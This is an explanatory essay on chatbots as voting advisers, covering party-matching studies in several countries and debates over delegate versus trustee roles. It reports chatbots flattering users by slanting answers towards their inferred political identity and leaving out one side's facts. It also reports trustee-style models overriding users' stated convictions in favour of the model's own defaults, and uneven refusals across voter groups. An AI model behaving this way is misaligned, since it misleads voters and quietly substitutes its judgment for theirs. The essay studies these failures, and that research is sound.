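Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position, and *wᵢ* is the issue's importance to the voter. Complete agreement scores zero, every disagreement lowers the score, and the site recommends the party with the highest score.

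The two voters from the first section both stand at 9 on immigration and 2 on climate. Suppose party P stands at 10 on immigration and 9 on climate, and party Q at 3 and 2. For the voter who rates immigration 5 for importance and climate 1, P scores −(5 × 1 + 1 × 7) = −12 and Q scores −(5 × 6 + 1 × 0) = −30, so the site recommends P. For the voter with the opposite priorities, P scores −(1 × 1 + 5 × 7) = −36 and Q scores −(1 × 6 + 5 × 0) = −6, so the site recommends Q.

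The rule used to measure distance can also determine which party matches a voter best. Suppose party A is 5, 0 and 0 points away from the voter on three issues, and party B is 2 points away on each.

| Rule | Party A | Party B | Closer party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the distances | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | A |
| Add the squared distances | 25 + 0 + 0 = 25 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | B |
| Add the distances, counting the first issue twice | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | B |

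Adding distances lets full agreement on two issues offset a large disagreement on the third, while squaring them makes one large disagreement count heavily against a party. The better method depends on whether the voter could accept party A's position on the first issue, and questionnaires rarely include that question.

Another rule ignores distance altogether. George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald, in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting* (1989), proposed that voters care about which side a party is on and how strongly it takes that side. Their rule multiplies the voter's distance from the neutral point by the party's. On a scale from 1 to 11 the neutral point is 6, so a mildly restrictive voter at 7 on immigration gives a party at 8 a score of 1 × 2 = 2, and a party at 11 a score of 1 × 5 = 5. The directional rule therefore matches this voter to the most restrictive party, although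 it is four points away and the other party is only one. (The full theory makes an exception for parties that voters regard as too extreme.)

Users can look up and criticise the rule a voting advice application uses to match them with parties, but nobody outside the company behind a chatbot can tell which rule produced an answer, or whether the next answer will follow the same one.

### A test on 6,022 German voters

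In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, William Atkinson and Paul Saproza of LUISS University in Rome asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, which party each of 6,022 people should vote for. These were all the people in the German election survey who said they had voted in 2025. The researchers gave the model each person's positions on taxes, immigration and climate, with the importance ratings, but no age, gender or party loyalty. It had to answer with only a party name. They then compared Gemini's choice with the person's actual vote and with the congruence formula's pick, which they calculated using seven parties' positions from a 2024 survey of country experts.

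For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It recommended the party they had voted for to just over a third, and a party further from their views to about 12%. The average gain in congruence was 7.84. Since the highest importance rating is 5, this is like moving a voter's party 7.84/5 ≈ 1.6 points closer on an issue the voter considers very important.

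An actual vote is a fairly easy benchmark to beat. People also vote on pensions, foreign policy, party leaders and likely coalitions, so a program that uses only three issues should usually pick a party closer to their views on those three than the one they voted for. The formula is a harder benchmark. Gemini matched its choice for 68% of voters and picked a party further from their views for the other 32%.

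When Gemini disagreed with the formula, it usually chose another party on the same side of politics. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to 19 or 20% and just under 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to less than 2% of voters, compared with 5% for the formula, and gave most of the formula's Die Linke matches the centre-left SPD instead. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, which is hard to place on a left-right scale. Gemini also recommended the CDU/CSU to a sizeable group whom the formula had matched with the SPD.

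When the researchers repeated the whole test, 85% of voters got the same party again. A voting advice application would have given every voter the same result both times. The parties' overall shares barely changed, however, so the preference for the AfD appeared in both runs. A user who asked several times and took the most common answer would get more consistent advice, but it would still favor the AfD.

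Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini might be applying something like the directional rule. This would explain why it recommended the AfD to moderately restrictive voters. But the same rule should have sent many left-leaning voters past the SPD to Die Linke, and Gemini did the opposite. Alternatively, Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. Suppose a voter stands at 9 on immigration, the AfD at 11 and the CDU/CSU at 8. The CDU/CSU is closer to the voter, but a model that places it at 6 will recommend the AfD. The model would then have matched the voter correctly using a questionable party position, which the voter could not detect from a one-word answer.

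The predicted gain from the advice was 43% higher for voters with the lowest level of political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Users of voting advice applications tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics, so the researchers hope that chatbots could reach the people those applications miss. But chatbots may also miss older voters, who stood to gain more from the advice than younger voters in the German study. *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, by de León, Votta and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens in which 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask an AI tool for election advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

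The study's design also differs from ordinary chatbot use. The researchers uploaded voters' answers in files of 20 people, so the model's advice to one voter may have depended on the other 19 voters' answers. Most people would describe their views in a sentence or two, perhaps in a chat that contained months of earlier conversation, rather than as three numbers from 1 to 11 and three from 1 to 5.

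### Perfect matches that chatbots missed

Chatbots did worse in tests that used longer lists of opinions. The civil liberties group Liberties created profiles of Hungarian voters from parties' own answers to the questionnaire of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, so each profile matched one party perfectly. In March 2026 the group's researchers gave five profiles to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. For each profile, they asked each chatbot ten times whom to vote for and ten times how closely the views matched each party, for a total of 200 answers. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives early results for the two profiles that match Fidesz, the governing party, and Tisza, its main challenger. The table shows the answers about whom to vote for.

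| Profile | Chatbot | Right party came first | Answer mentioned Tisza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | ChatGPT | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fidesz | Gemini | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Tisza | ChatGPT | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Tisza | Gemini | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In half of its answers to the Tisza profile, ChatGPT presented the Democratic Coalition as the closest match. This small party had little chance of winning the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. Tisza later defeated Fidesz and won a two-thirds majority.

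Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A chatbot that named Tisza a quarter of the time would still have a 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6% chance of missing it ten times in a row. A press report on the final study, GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, says that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases, which would mean one success in ten instead of none. But chance is unlikely to explain why Gemini gave ten correct answers for Fidesz and one for Tisza.

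The percentages were even less reliable. ChatGPT rated the same Fidesz profile as a 25–35% match with the MSZP party in one answer and a 60–70% match in another. It gave percentages to several parties that were not standing, but never gave one to Tisza. Gemini sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile, despite large differences between them. According to GMX, 96% of answers in the final study mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. The prompts did not list the parties, so each chatbot had to work out which parties were standing.

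Many answers began with a warning that the system could not tell anyone how to vote. Simon, who leads Liberties' technology programme, explains in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the chatbots often ranked the parties anyway, and that the cautious opening may have made the ranking more credible. Simon also criticises the chatbots for ignoring tactical voting and possible coalitions. Most voting advice applications ignore these too, but a chatbot can take them into account if the user raises them, as Claude did when Mia Taylor wanted to keep a candidate out of the mayoral runoff.

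The Dutch data protection authority found a similar imbalance when it compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, another voting advice application, before the October 2025 general election. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025) reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56% of answers, and in over 80% of one chatbot's answers. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives shares of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The centre-right CDA almost never appeared, even when the user's views matched its positions exactly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). As in Germany, chatbots often recommended the far-right party to right-leaning voters and a large, well-known left-wing party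 to left-leaning voters.

In Denmark, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper-style election quiz. They asked several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to recommend a party to each voter. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* says the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, one of the country's traditional governing parties.

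The Danish team also had the models answer political questions themselves. Their default answers were centrist or left of centre, closest to the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative. If the models' recommendations simply followed their own answers, they would recommend those two parties too often. But neither is among the three that the university singles out, and Liberal Alliance is well to the right. A model's own answers to a political quiz are therefore a poor guide to the mistakes it will make when advising others.

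### When several parties fit equally well

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) used 36,300 invented voter profiles to test five models with web search: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. The experiment ran in the last week before Japan's lower house election of February 2026. Each prompt gave the voter's gender and region, said whether they lived in a city or the countryside, and listed eleven parties. Except in a control group, it also stated the voter's most important issue and their opinion on it, which was the only opinion given.

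The voter's opinions affected the models' recommendations far more than demographics did. Changing the voter from a man to a woman lowered the share of recommendations for the governing Liberal Democratic Party by 0.5 to 7 percentage points. Opposition to changing Japan's pacifist constitution raised the Communist Party's share by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. Support for a ban on corporate donations raised that share by 34 to almost 100 points. The Communist Party holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, according to Hall's essay.

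But other parties also fitted these voters. Whenever the Communist Party took a left-leaning position on an issue, at least one other party shared it, most often the small Social Democratic Party. If a voter states a single opinion and two parties share it, the formula puts both at distance zero, so they tie. A voting advice application would show both parties, but the chatbots had to name one, and they usually chose the same one. Much of the convergence is therefore not a matching error, though it still matters to voters who never hear about the other parties that agree with them.

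Some of the recommendations were worse matches. Favouring friendlier relations with China raised the Communist Party's share of GPT-5 Mini's recommendations by 60 percentage points. But the party had answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether Japan should strengthen those ties, while two other parties were clearly in favour. Wanting more foreign workers raised the Liberal Democrats' share in the same model by 72 points, though that party had taken no side on the issue and three others leaned towards accepting more. The Communists' share hardly changed for voters who wanted more foreign workers or a lower consumption tax, even though the researchers classed both opinions as left-leaning.

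When given no opinions, the models showed no general preference for the left. Three of the five recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of cases, and the other two refused to name a party more than half the time.

### Fame, open websites and blocked newspapers

One suspected cause of these patterns is how often a party appears in a model's training data. If a party's name often appears there next to words like "immigration", the model will readily produce that name when a user mentions immigration. Atkinson and Saproza suggest this as a reason for the extra AfD recommendations, since the party's rise has attracted enormous media coverage. It would also explain the results for the two well-known Dutch parties and the failure to recognise Tisza, which rose only after 2024, too late to appear in much of the text used to train older models. The Danish results are harder to explain this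 way, because the models favoured the Moderates, a party only a few years old, over Venstre, which has been prominent for generations.

Miyazaki and Hall emphasise another cause, the material a chatbot can read when it searches the web. The Japanese Communist Party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, on a free website. Many of Japan's large commercial newspapers try to keep AI companies out with robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that automated programs should not visit. Two of them, Asahi and Nikkei, have also sued the AI company Perplexity. In 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party websites were the most common type of source, and most of the links to party websites in those answers led to the Communist Party's site.

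When the researchers asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations, the models reliably identified newspapers and broadcasters but labelled some party pages as news. Labelling *Akahata* as news is an understandable mistake, because it is a real newspaper that belongs to a party.

The experiment's results suggest that these open and closed websites are at most part of the reason the models converged on the Communists, though Stanford University's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* presents them as the reason. The version of Grok that searched only the web cited Nikkei about twice as often as the Communist Party's site (5,922 links against 2,929), yet it still raised the Communists' share by 97 points for voters who opposed changing the constitution. When the researchers repeated the test in March with web search switched off, the shift to the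 Communists was as strong as before in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, and much weaker but still present in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

Web access therefore seems to strengthen the pattern in some models without creating it. Free party websites may also affect models during training, because developers collect training text with similar programs, but the experiment did not test this. Its warning about the future does not depend on such an effect. If newspapers manage to block AI companies and parties keep their sites open, chatbots will have to rely more on what parties write about themselves. Hall proposes that independent bodies publish party positions in a form that any model can read, which a later section examines.

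Reliance on party material would matter less if chatbots checked it, but whether they correct or endorse a campaign message that a user repeats can depend on the chatbot and the party. EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* describes a test in which fact-checkers asked four chatbots questions that contained campaign messages from Fidesz and Tisza. ChatGPT and Copilot repeated none of Fidesz's inaccurate claims, Gemini reinforced the error in half of the cases, and Grok repeated false or misleading elements in five of its eight answers. With Tisza's messages, Copilot made errors in five answers, and the other three chatbots made one mistake each.

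### Why the German results look better

The German and Hungarian results differ partly because the tests used different benchmarks. The headline German result compares Gemini's advice with people's actual votes. In about 88% of cases, the party Gemini recommended was at least as close to the voter's views as the party they had voted for. The Hungarian test counted only the one perfect match as correct. When only the closest party counts, Gemini was right for 68% of the German voters, still far better than its one success in ten with the Tisza profile.

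The German study also used a real electorate, in which most people fit a large party. Suppose a chatbot finds the right party for 75% of voters who fit one of four large parties, but for only 10% of those who fit one of three small ones. If 90% of voters fit a large party, it scores 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 10% = 68.5% overall. If researchers test the same number of profiles for each party, as Liberties did in Hungary, the same chatbot scores (4 × 75% + 3 × 10%)/7 ≈ 47%. The German average can therefore hide failures on small parties that the other tests are designed to find. Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, a party that dates from 2024, much as the chatbots in Hungary missed Tisza, which won the election there. This had little effect on the German average because the BSW was small.

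The German prompt also made the task easier. It contained the numbers and weights that the formula needs, on three issues that clearly divide the German parties. The Hungarian prompts contained long lists of views without indicating which mattered most, and the Japanese ones contained a single opinion. The results suggest that a chatbot can match voters to parties reasonably well if it knows the parties and has the voter's positions and priorities in a usable form. They provide much less support for relying on a chatbot when a party is new or when the user has typed only a couple of sentences.

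### How newer chatbots respond

Better models have not removed the Japanese pattern. On 17 March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall tested the strongest models that four companies then offered (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 100 profiles each. With web search, a left-leaning opinion raised the Communist Party's share of recommendations by 39 to 60 percentage points. The effect was about as large without search for the three models that gave usable answers that way. The models could find the election result online because the vote had already taken place, but this is unlikely to have led them to recommend a party that had won so few seats.

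The companies' stated policies are more cautious than these answers. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users asked explicitly. When Hall later asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a congressional race in Florida, it declined to recommend a candidate, explained what was on the ballot and offered to compare the parties' positions with Hall's own values. Hall considers this an improvement on earlier models, but complains that the comparison merely repeated candidates' claims, such as that they cared about affordability, without checking their voting records.

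Chatbots often stop refusing to recommend a party once the user provides more information. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every Japanese profile that contained no opinion but none that contained one. Chatbots can also refuse voters on one side more often than those on the other. In the main experiment, GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16% of those with left-leaning ones. It refused 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

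American chatbots were still recommending candidates in the autumn of 2026. NPR tested five chatbots, and four of them produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR the day before the midterm elections in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. These results don't show whether the candidates suited the voter.

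The same report covers a study by the consultancy Dewey Square Group, which checked seven chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting. In October, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Voters can check answers to these questions with election offices, which publish the single correct answer, but party positions are harder to look up and no official page shows which party fits a voter's views.

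## Should an assistant follow what users say or judge what is good for them?

The chatbots in these party-matching tests took a voter's opinions as given. An assistant could also judge whether those opinions serve the voter's own aims. Suppose a tenant supports rent control because she expects it to make flats easier to find, but the assistant has good evidence that it would make them scarcer. An assistant acting as her delegate would vote for rent control because she supports it, while one acting as her trustee would vote against it because she wants flats to be easier to find.

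### The case for each role

The tenant may have reasons the assistant doesn't know about. She might care more about keeping her current flat than about finding another, or she might want landlords to have less power. Even if she is wrong, the vote is hers, and she loses it if it counts only when the assistant agrees with her. A delegate is also easier to hold to account. She can compare its vote with what she told it, whereas a trustee's vote depends on a forecast of her life under each outcome, which she can't easily check.

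This argument is stronger for AI than for Burke, who represented one city, because a single model could misjudge the interests of millions of users in the same way. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, warn that a general move towards AI trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models. There is also some evidence that people want to keep control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents in everyday life and work. Respondents often liked the idea of an agent doing most of a task, but wanted to stay involved, supervise it or make the final decision.

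The case for the trustee is that most voters know little about most of what is on a ballot, so a delegate copies their mistakes as faithfully as their values. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, suggested that an AI should act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to think. On that view, the trustee represents the tenant more faithfully than the delegate does, because the tenant would stop supporting rent control if she saw the evidence.

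Before California's June 2026 primary, the blogger Scott Alexander described his politics to Claude in a few sentences and asked for advice on ten races he found difficult (Astral Codex Ten, *Use AI This Election*). Claude recommended the candidate he eventually chose in five races and his second choice in three. He disagreed with the other two recommendations but could see the reasons for them. He then asked Claude to ignore his beliefs and recommend whomever it would choose if it knew nothing about him. Four recommendations changed, and he liked three of the new ones better. This was one person's informal test, and he made up his mind after reading the advice, so Claude's advice may have caused some of the agreement. Still, it suggests that a short statement of someone's values can be a worse guide to their considered choice than no statement.

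### An experiment with invented voters

Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles using 100 fictional voters, made up of 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o wrote a biography for each. The researchers chose ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, more immigration and universal healthcare, and five on which experts largely agree: restricting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, fluoridating water and requiring vaccination for public school. They worded each policy in two opposite ways, so that a yes to one version meant a no to the other.

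Four models from 2024 (Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) first gave their default stance on every policy, using a prompt that described no voter. As delegates, they predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they rated from 0 to 100 how well each person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

The researchers used two such formulas. One takes scores for six five-year periods, *u*₀ to *u*₅, and gives each later period less weight:

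*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

The simpler one takes a single short-term score and a single long-term score:

*U* = *α* × short-term score + (1 − *α*) × long-term score

When the weight *α* is near 1, the six-period formula counts the distant future almost as much as the present, while the simpler formula gives the future almost no weight.

Take an invented policy for which "yes" scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 40. The simpler formula gives

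yes: 30*α* + 80(1 − *α*) = 80 − 50*α*
no: 60*α* + 40(1 − *α*) = 40 + 20*α*

The two are equal when 70*α* = 40, or *α* ≈ 0.57. The trustee votes yes below that weight and no above it. Suppose instead that, in the six-period formula, "yes" scores 30 for the first five years and 60 in every later period, while "no" scores 50 throughout. The trustee then votes no when *α* is below about 0.71 and yes when it is above. The results below are for trustees that weight the long term heavily, whichever formula they use.

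A delegate and a trustee can disagree even when it makes no difference how the trustee weighs the short term against the long term. One of the profiles, Margaret Thompson, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a state pension for everyone over 65, citing her belief in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it, so it would vote yes at any value of *α*. The vote changed because the trustee considered Margaret's income and gave her principles little or no weight. Some of the trustee prompts listed money, relationships, happiness and career as things to consider, and none mentioned living by one's convictions. Claude did give weight to the convictions of Maria, a Republican who cares for elderly parents. It scored universal healthcare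 at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term for her, and its absence at 75 and 50, so her vote flips at *α* = 0.5.

### Whose votes changed

On the contested policies, trustees voted in line with the model's default stance much more often than delegates did.

| Contested policies | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
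| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Average support for more immigration, which all four models favour by default, rose from 59% to 92%. Votes also moved towards expert opinion where there was a consensus. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%. But the models' default stances already matched expert opinion on nearly all of the policies with a consensus. A trustee that always drifted towards its default would therefore produce both results, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees followed the evidence or their defaults.

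Reversing the wording of proposals also exposed contradictory votes. Claude Haiku's trustees voted to allow genetically modified food for every profile, then voted to ban it in 86% of cases. GPT-4o mini's trustees also voted to allow it for every profile, then voted to ban it in 97% of cases. The smaller models apparently tended to score adopting any proposal higher than not adopting it. The larger models did better on immigration, where the share of votes against reducing it rose from 68% to 96% for Claude Sonnet and from 70% to 93% for GPT-4o.

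Republican profiles account for all of the average shift on contested policies. They make up 36% of the sample and moved 43 points, which adds about 15.5 points (0.36 × 43) to the average. Independents add less than one point, and Democrats subtract about two. On the policies with an expert consensus, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% among Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% among low-income profiles.

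A sceptic can read the table as a liberal model overruling conservatives. A more hopeful reader can see a model responding to users' interests, since free healthcare, housing and pensions would bring the largest gains to people with little money, and low-income profiles moved 22 points while high-income ones moved five. Both readings may be partly right, but the experiment cannot separate them because it has no outside measure of what would benefit anyone.

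Margaret and the other voters in the study are invented, so the researchers could not check the delegates' predictions against real votes or ask the voters whether they minded. An invented person also has no interests beyond those the model assigns. Using real voters might have settled some of this. The profiles are probably also more partisan than real people. The interview study by Park and colleagues found that models exaggerate how closely opinions follow ideology, so the delegates may have made Republicans look more opposed to the default than they are, which would inflate the shift. Fulay and colleagues suggest repeating the test with people who can say whether they endorse a trustee's reasoning once they understand the tradeoff.

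### When an assistant agrees too readily

A trustee may overrule the tenant. Sycophancy is the opposite failure, in which the assistant never tells her that rent control might not get her a flat. Fulay and colleagues describe this as giving too much weight to the short term, since agreement is pleasant now and accurate information is useful later. Training on user approval encourages sycophancy, as a later section explains. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that the model had become unusually agreeable, as Andrew Hall recounts in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

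People seem to prefer political answers without a slant when they judge them calmly. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked a representative sample of Americans to rate the slant and quality of several models' answers to contested questions. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Republicans and Democrats each rated answers leaning toward their own party higher than the other party did, but that both groups and independents gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. Hall adds that the same people may still enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them while they are using it.

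### Inferring politics from identity

An assistant can be sycophantic towards an opinion the user has never expressed. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguished users' stated political identity from their stated opinions. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts described the user as belonging to one of nine American political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

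The user's identity alone shifted all 13 models. The table shows how much further right each of three models shifted for right-leaning users than for left-leaning users. A model that shifted 5 points right for right-leaning users and 4 points left for left-leaning users would score 9.

| Model | Identity only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
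| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the politics it associated with the user's group, but away from opinions the user stated. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi K2.5's main weakness.

Some models even followed a user's group label over the opinion the user stated. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right.

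The judges found that responses left out one side's facts or arguments in 9% of cases when the models knew nothing about the user, 20% when they knew the user's identity and 28% when they knew their opinion. Someone who has only mentioned their background has less reason to suspect that the assistant is slanting its answer towards them than someone who has stated an opinion.

The prompts probably made the effect stronger and harder to spot than in an ordinary chat. They included a description of the user's group, a request for an analysis for that user, and an instruction not to mention the group. The judges' scores matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.63 on 100 responses), so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

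Even a single sentence about a user's politics can greatly change a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The shift to the right was larger, and much of that difference is probably because the models had less room to move left.

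The same researchers asked the models what answer an unidentified user would want. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. A model's default stance may therefore be partly a guess about who is asking. If so, the trustees in the experiment with invented voters may have been drifting towards the opinions of an imagined user.

### What a wrong guess does to the user

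If 75% of a group favours lower taxes, an assistant that assumes every member does will be wrong about a quarter of them. Those people get an answer that fits the majority's view, and they can't tell from reading it that it would have been different if they hadn't mentioned their church or their job. Such an assistant would misread voters like Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who usually votes Republican but leans left on immigration.

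Alexander ran into a mild form of this. Claude apparently inferred from the word "liberal" in his prompt, correctly, that he was a Democrat, and then steered away from Republican candidates more than he wanted. He now plans to tell it that it may cross party lines when there is a convincing reason.

An assistant can do harm even when it guesses a user's views correctly. Hall imagines a user whose earlier chats show support for trans inclusion and who now asks about limits on gender-affirming care for minors. The assistant quietly makes the best case against the limits and leaves out the more restrictive guidelines that several European countries have adopted. Those guidelines might not change the user's mind, but a user who doesn't know about them cannot answer someone who brings them up.

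### Is it flattery or role-play?

Researchers disagree about whether to call all of this sycophancy. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models, the newest from 2024, on 418 statements from the German voting advice application Wahl-O-Mat. Each model had to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and the researchers compared its answers with the parties' answers. Identical answers earned one point, "neutral" paired with "agree" or "disagree" earned half a point, and opposite answers earned nothing.

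They then added a real politician's name, party, gender, birth year and education to the prompt. The prompt began either with "I am", which made the politician the user, or with "You are", which made the model play the politician. When the politician was the leader of the conservative CDU/CSU group, agreement with that party rose by about 24 points for GPT-4o, 12 for Command R+ and 2 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The two versions produced almost the same answers. A model that plays a politician is not flattering anyone, so the researchers argue that both results show "persona-based steerability", meaning that the model shifts towards whatever persona the prompt contains.

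In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues interpret similar shifts as sycophancy and report that personas from the far-right AfD had a stronger influence than others. The prompts used by Batzner and colleagues are ambiguous, because a model could reasonably treat "I am" followed by a party leader's details and a questionnaire as a request to fill in the form for that person. Fu's prompts asked for commentary on a news item, which is harder to interpret that way.

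For the user, the assistant's task matters more than what its behavior is called. An AI delegate ought to give its user's answers, so it needs to be steerable. An adviser that does the same presents the user's own opinions as independent advice. A small shift in a model's answers also doesn't prove that it resists the user's influence. Claude 3 Sonnet answered "neutral" so often that its agreement with the CDU/CSU before any role-play fell from 54% to 15% once the researchers stopped giving half points for neutral answers.

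### Hall's middle position

In Free Systems, Hall places AI voting advisers on a line between an "enlightened absolutist", which reshapes users' priorities because it claims to know better, and a sycophant that confirms whatever they believe. The adviser he proposes would accept the values users state and never infer them from demographic hints. It would check candidates' claims against their records and other evidence, separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and give a view only on the facts. It would tell users when it had too little information, which would happen often in minor local races.

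This approach resolves the tenant's case without overruling her. The adviser accepts that she wants a flat, explains the evidence on rent control, and leaves the vote to her. It works because she is there to decide. A delegate that votes for her when she is away still has to choose between the policy she stated and her aim, or contact her first.

Accepting users' values as they declare them also avoids the stereotyping that Fu and colleagues found, but it depends on users declaring enough about themselves. When Alexander mentioned that he favours building more housing, Claude treated him almost as a single-issue voter. Claude also tended to ignore fringe candidates because he had not mentioned that he likes to make idealistic choices in races that matter little. A reader of Hall's essay commented that most voters have not thought through the issues and need an adviser that asks questions.

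An assistant seems able to check facts independently when someone has already done the reporting. Alexander also asked Claude about a measure to renew a $48-a-year property tax for a group of community colleges. Claude described the colleges' past trouble with their accreditor and noted that a flooring company that held contracts with the colleges was the largest donor to the "yes" campaign, giving about half of the money raised. It leaned weakly towards yes and explained why a no vote was defensible. But an assistant can also get basic facts wrong. When Batzner and colleagues asked their six models for parties' official positions, the answers were often incorrect, especially for the two big parties of the centre.

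### Whether facts and values come apart

Hall considers whether immigration lowers wages and whether tax cuts pay for themselves to be factual questions, and how to balance liberty against collective welfare to be a question of values. An adviser that stayed neutral on everything would be useless on facts. In February 2024, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done society more harm. But Hall concedes in Free Systems that it is "enormously difficult" to decide when a question is factual and the evidence is settled. He asks developers to be open about how they decide rather than to get every case right at first.

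The five expert-consensus policies in the trustee experiment show why this choice is difficult. Someone may accept scientists' finding that approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat and still want to ban them so that a few companies do not control the seed supply. A parent can accept that vaccines work well and still object to making them compulsory. A voter may believe that tariffs make the country poorer overall but think the loss is worth bearing to save a factory town. In each case the experts agree on a fact, but the policy also depends on a value judgment that they have no special authority to make, and a trustee that votes with the experts on everyone's behalf is making that judgment itself.

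Most political questions involve both facts and values, so an adviser has to separate the two within each question. Even then, values affect which facts the user sees. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) points out that whoever selects and frames the evidence has power over the decision, even if every statement is true. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that an AI system can approximate neutrality but never fully achieve it.

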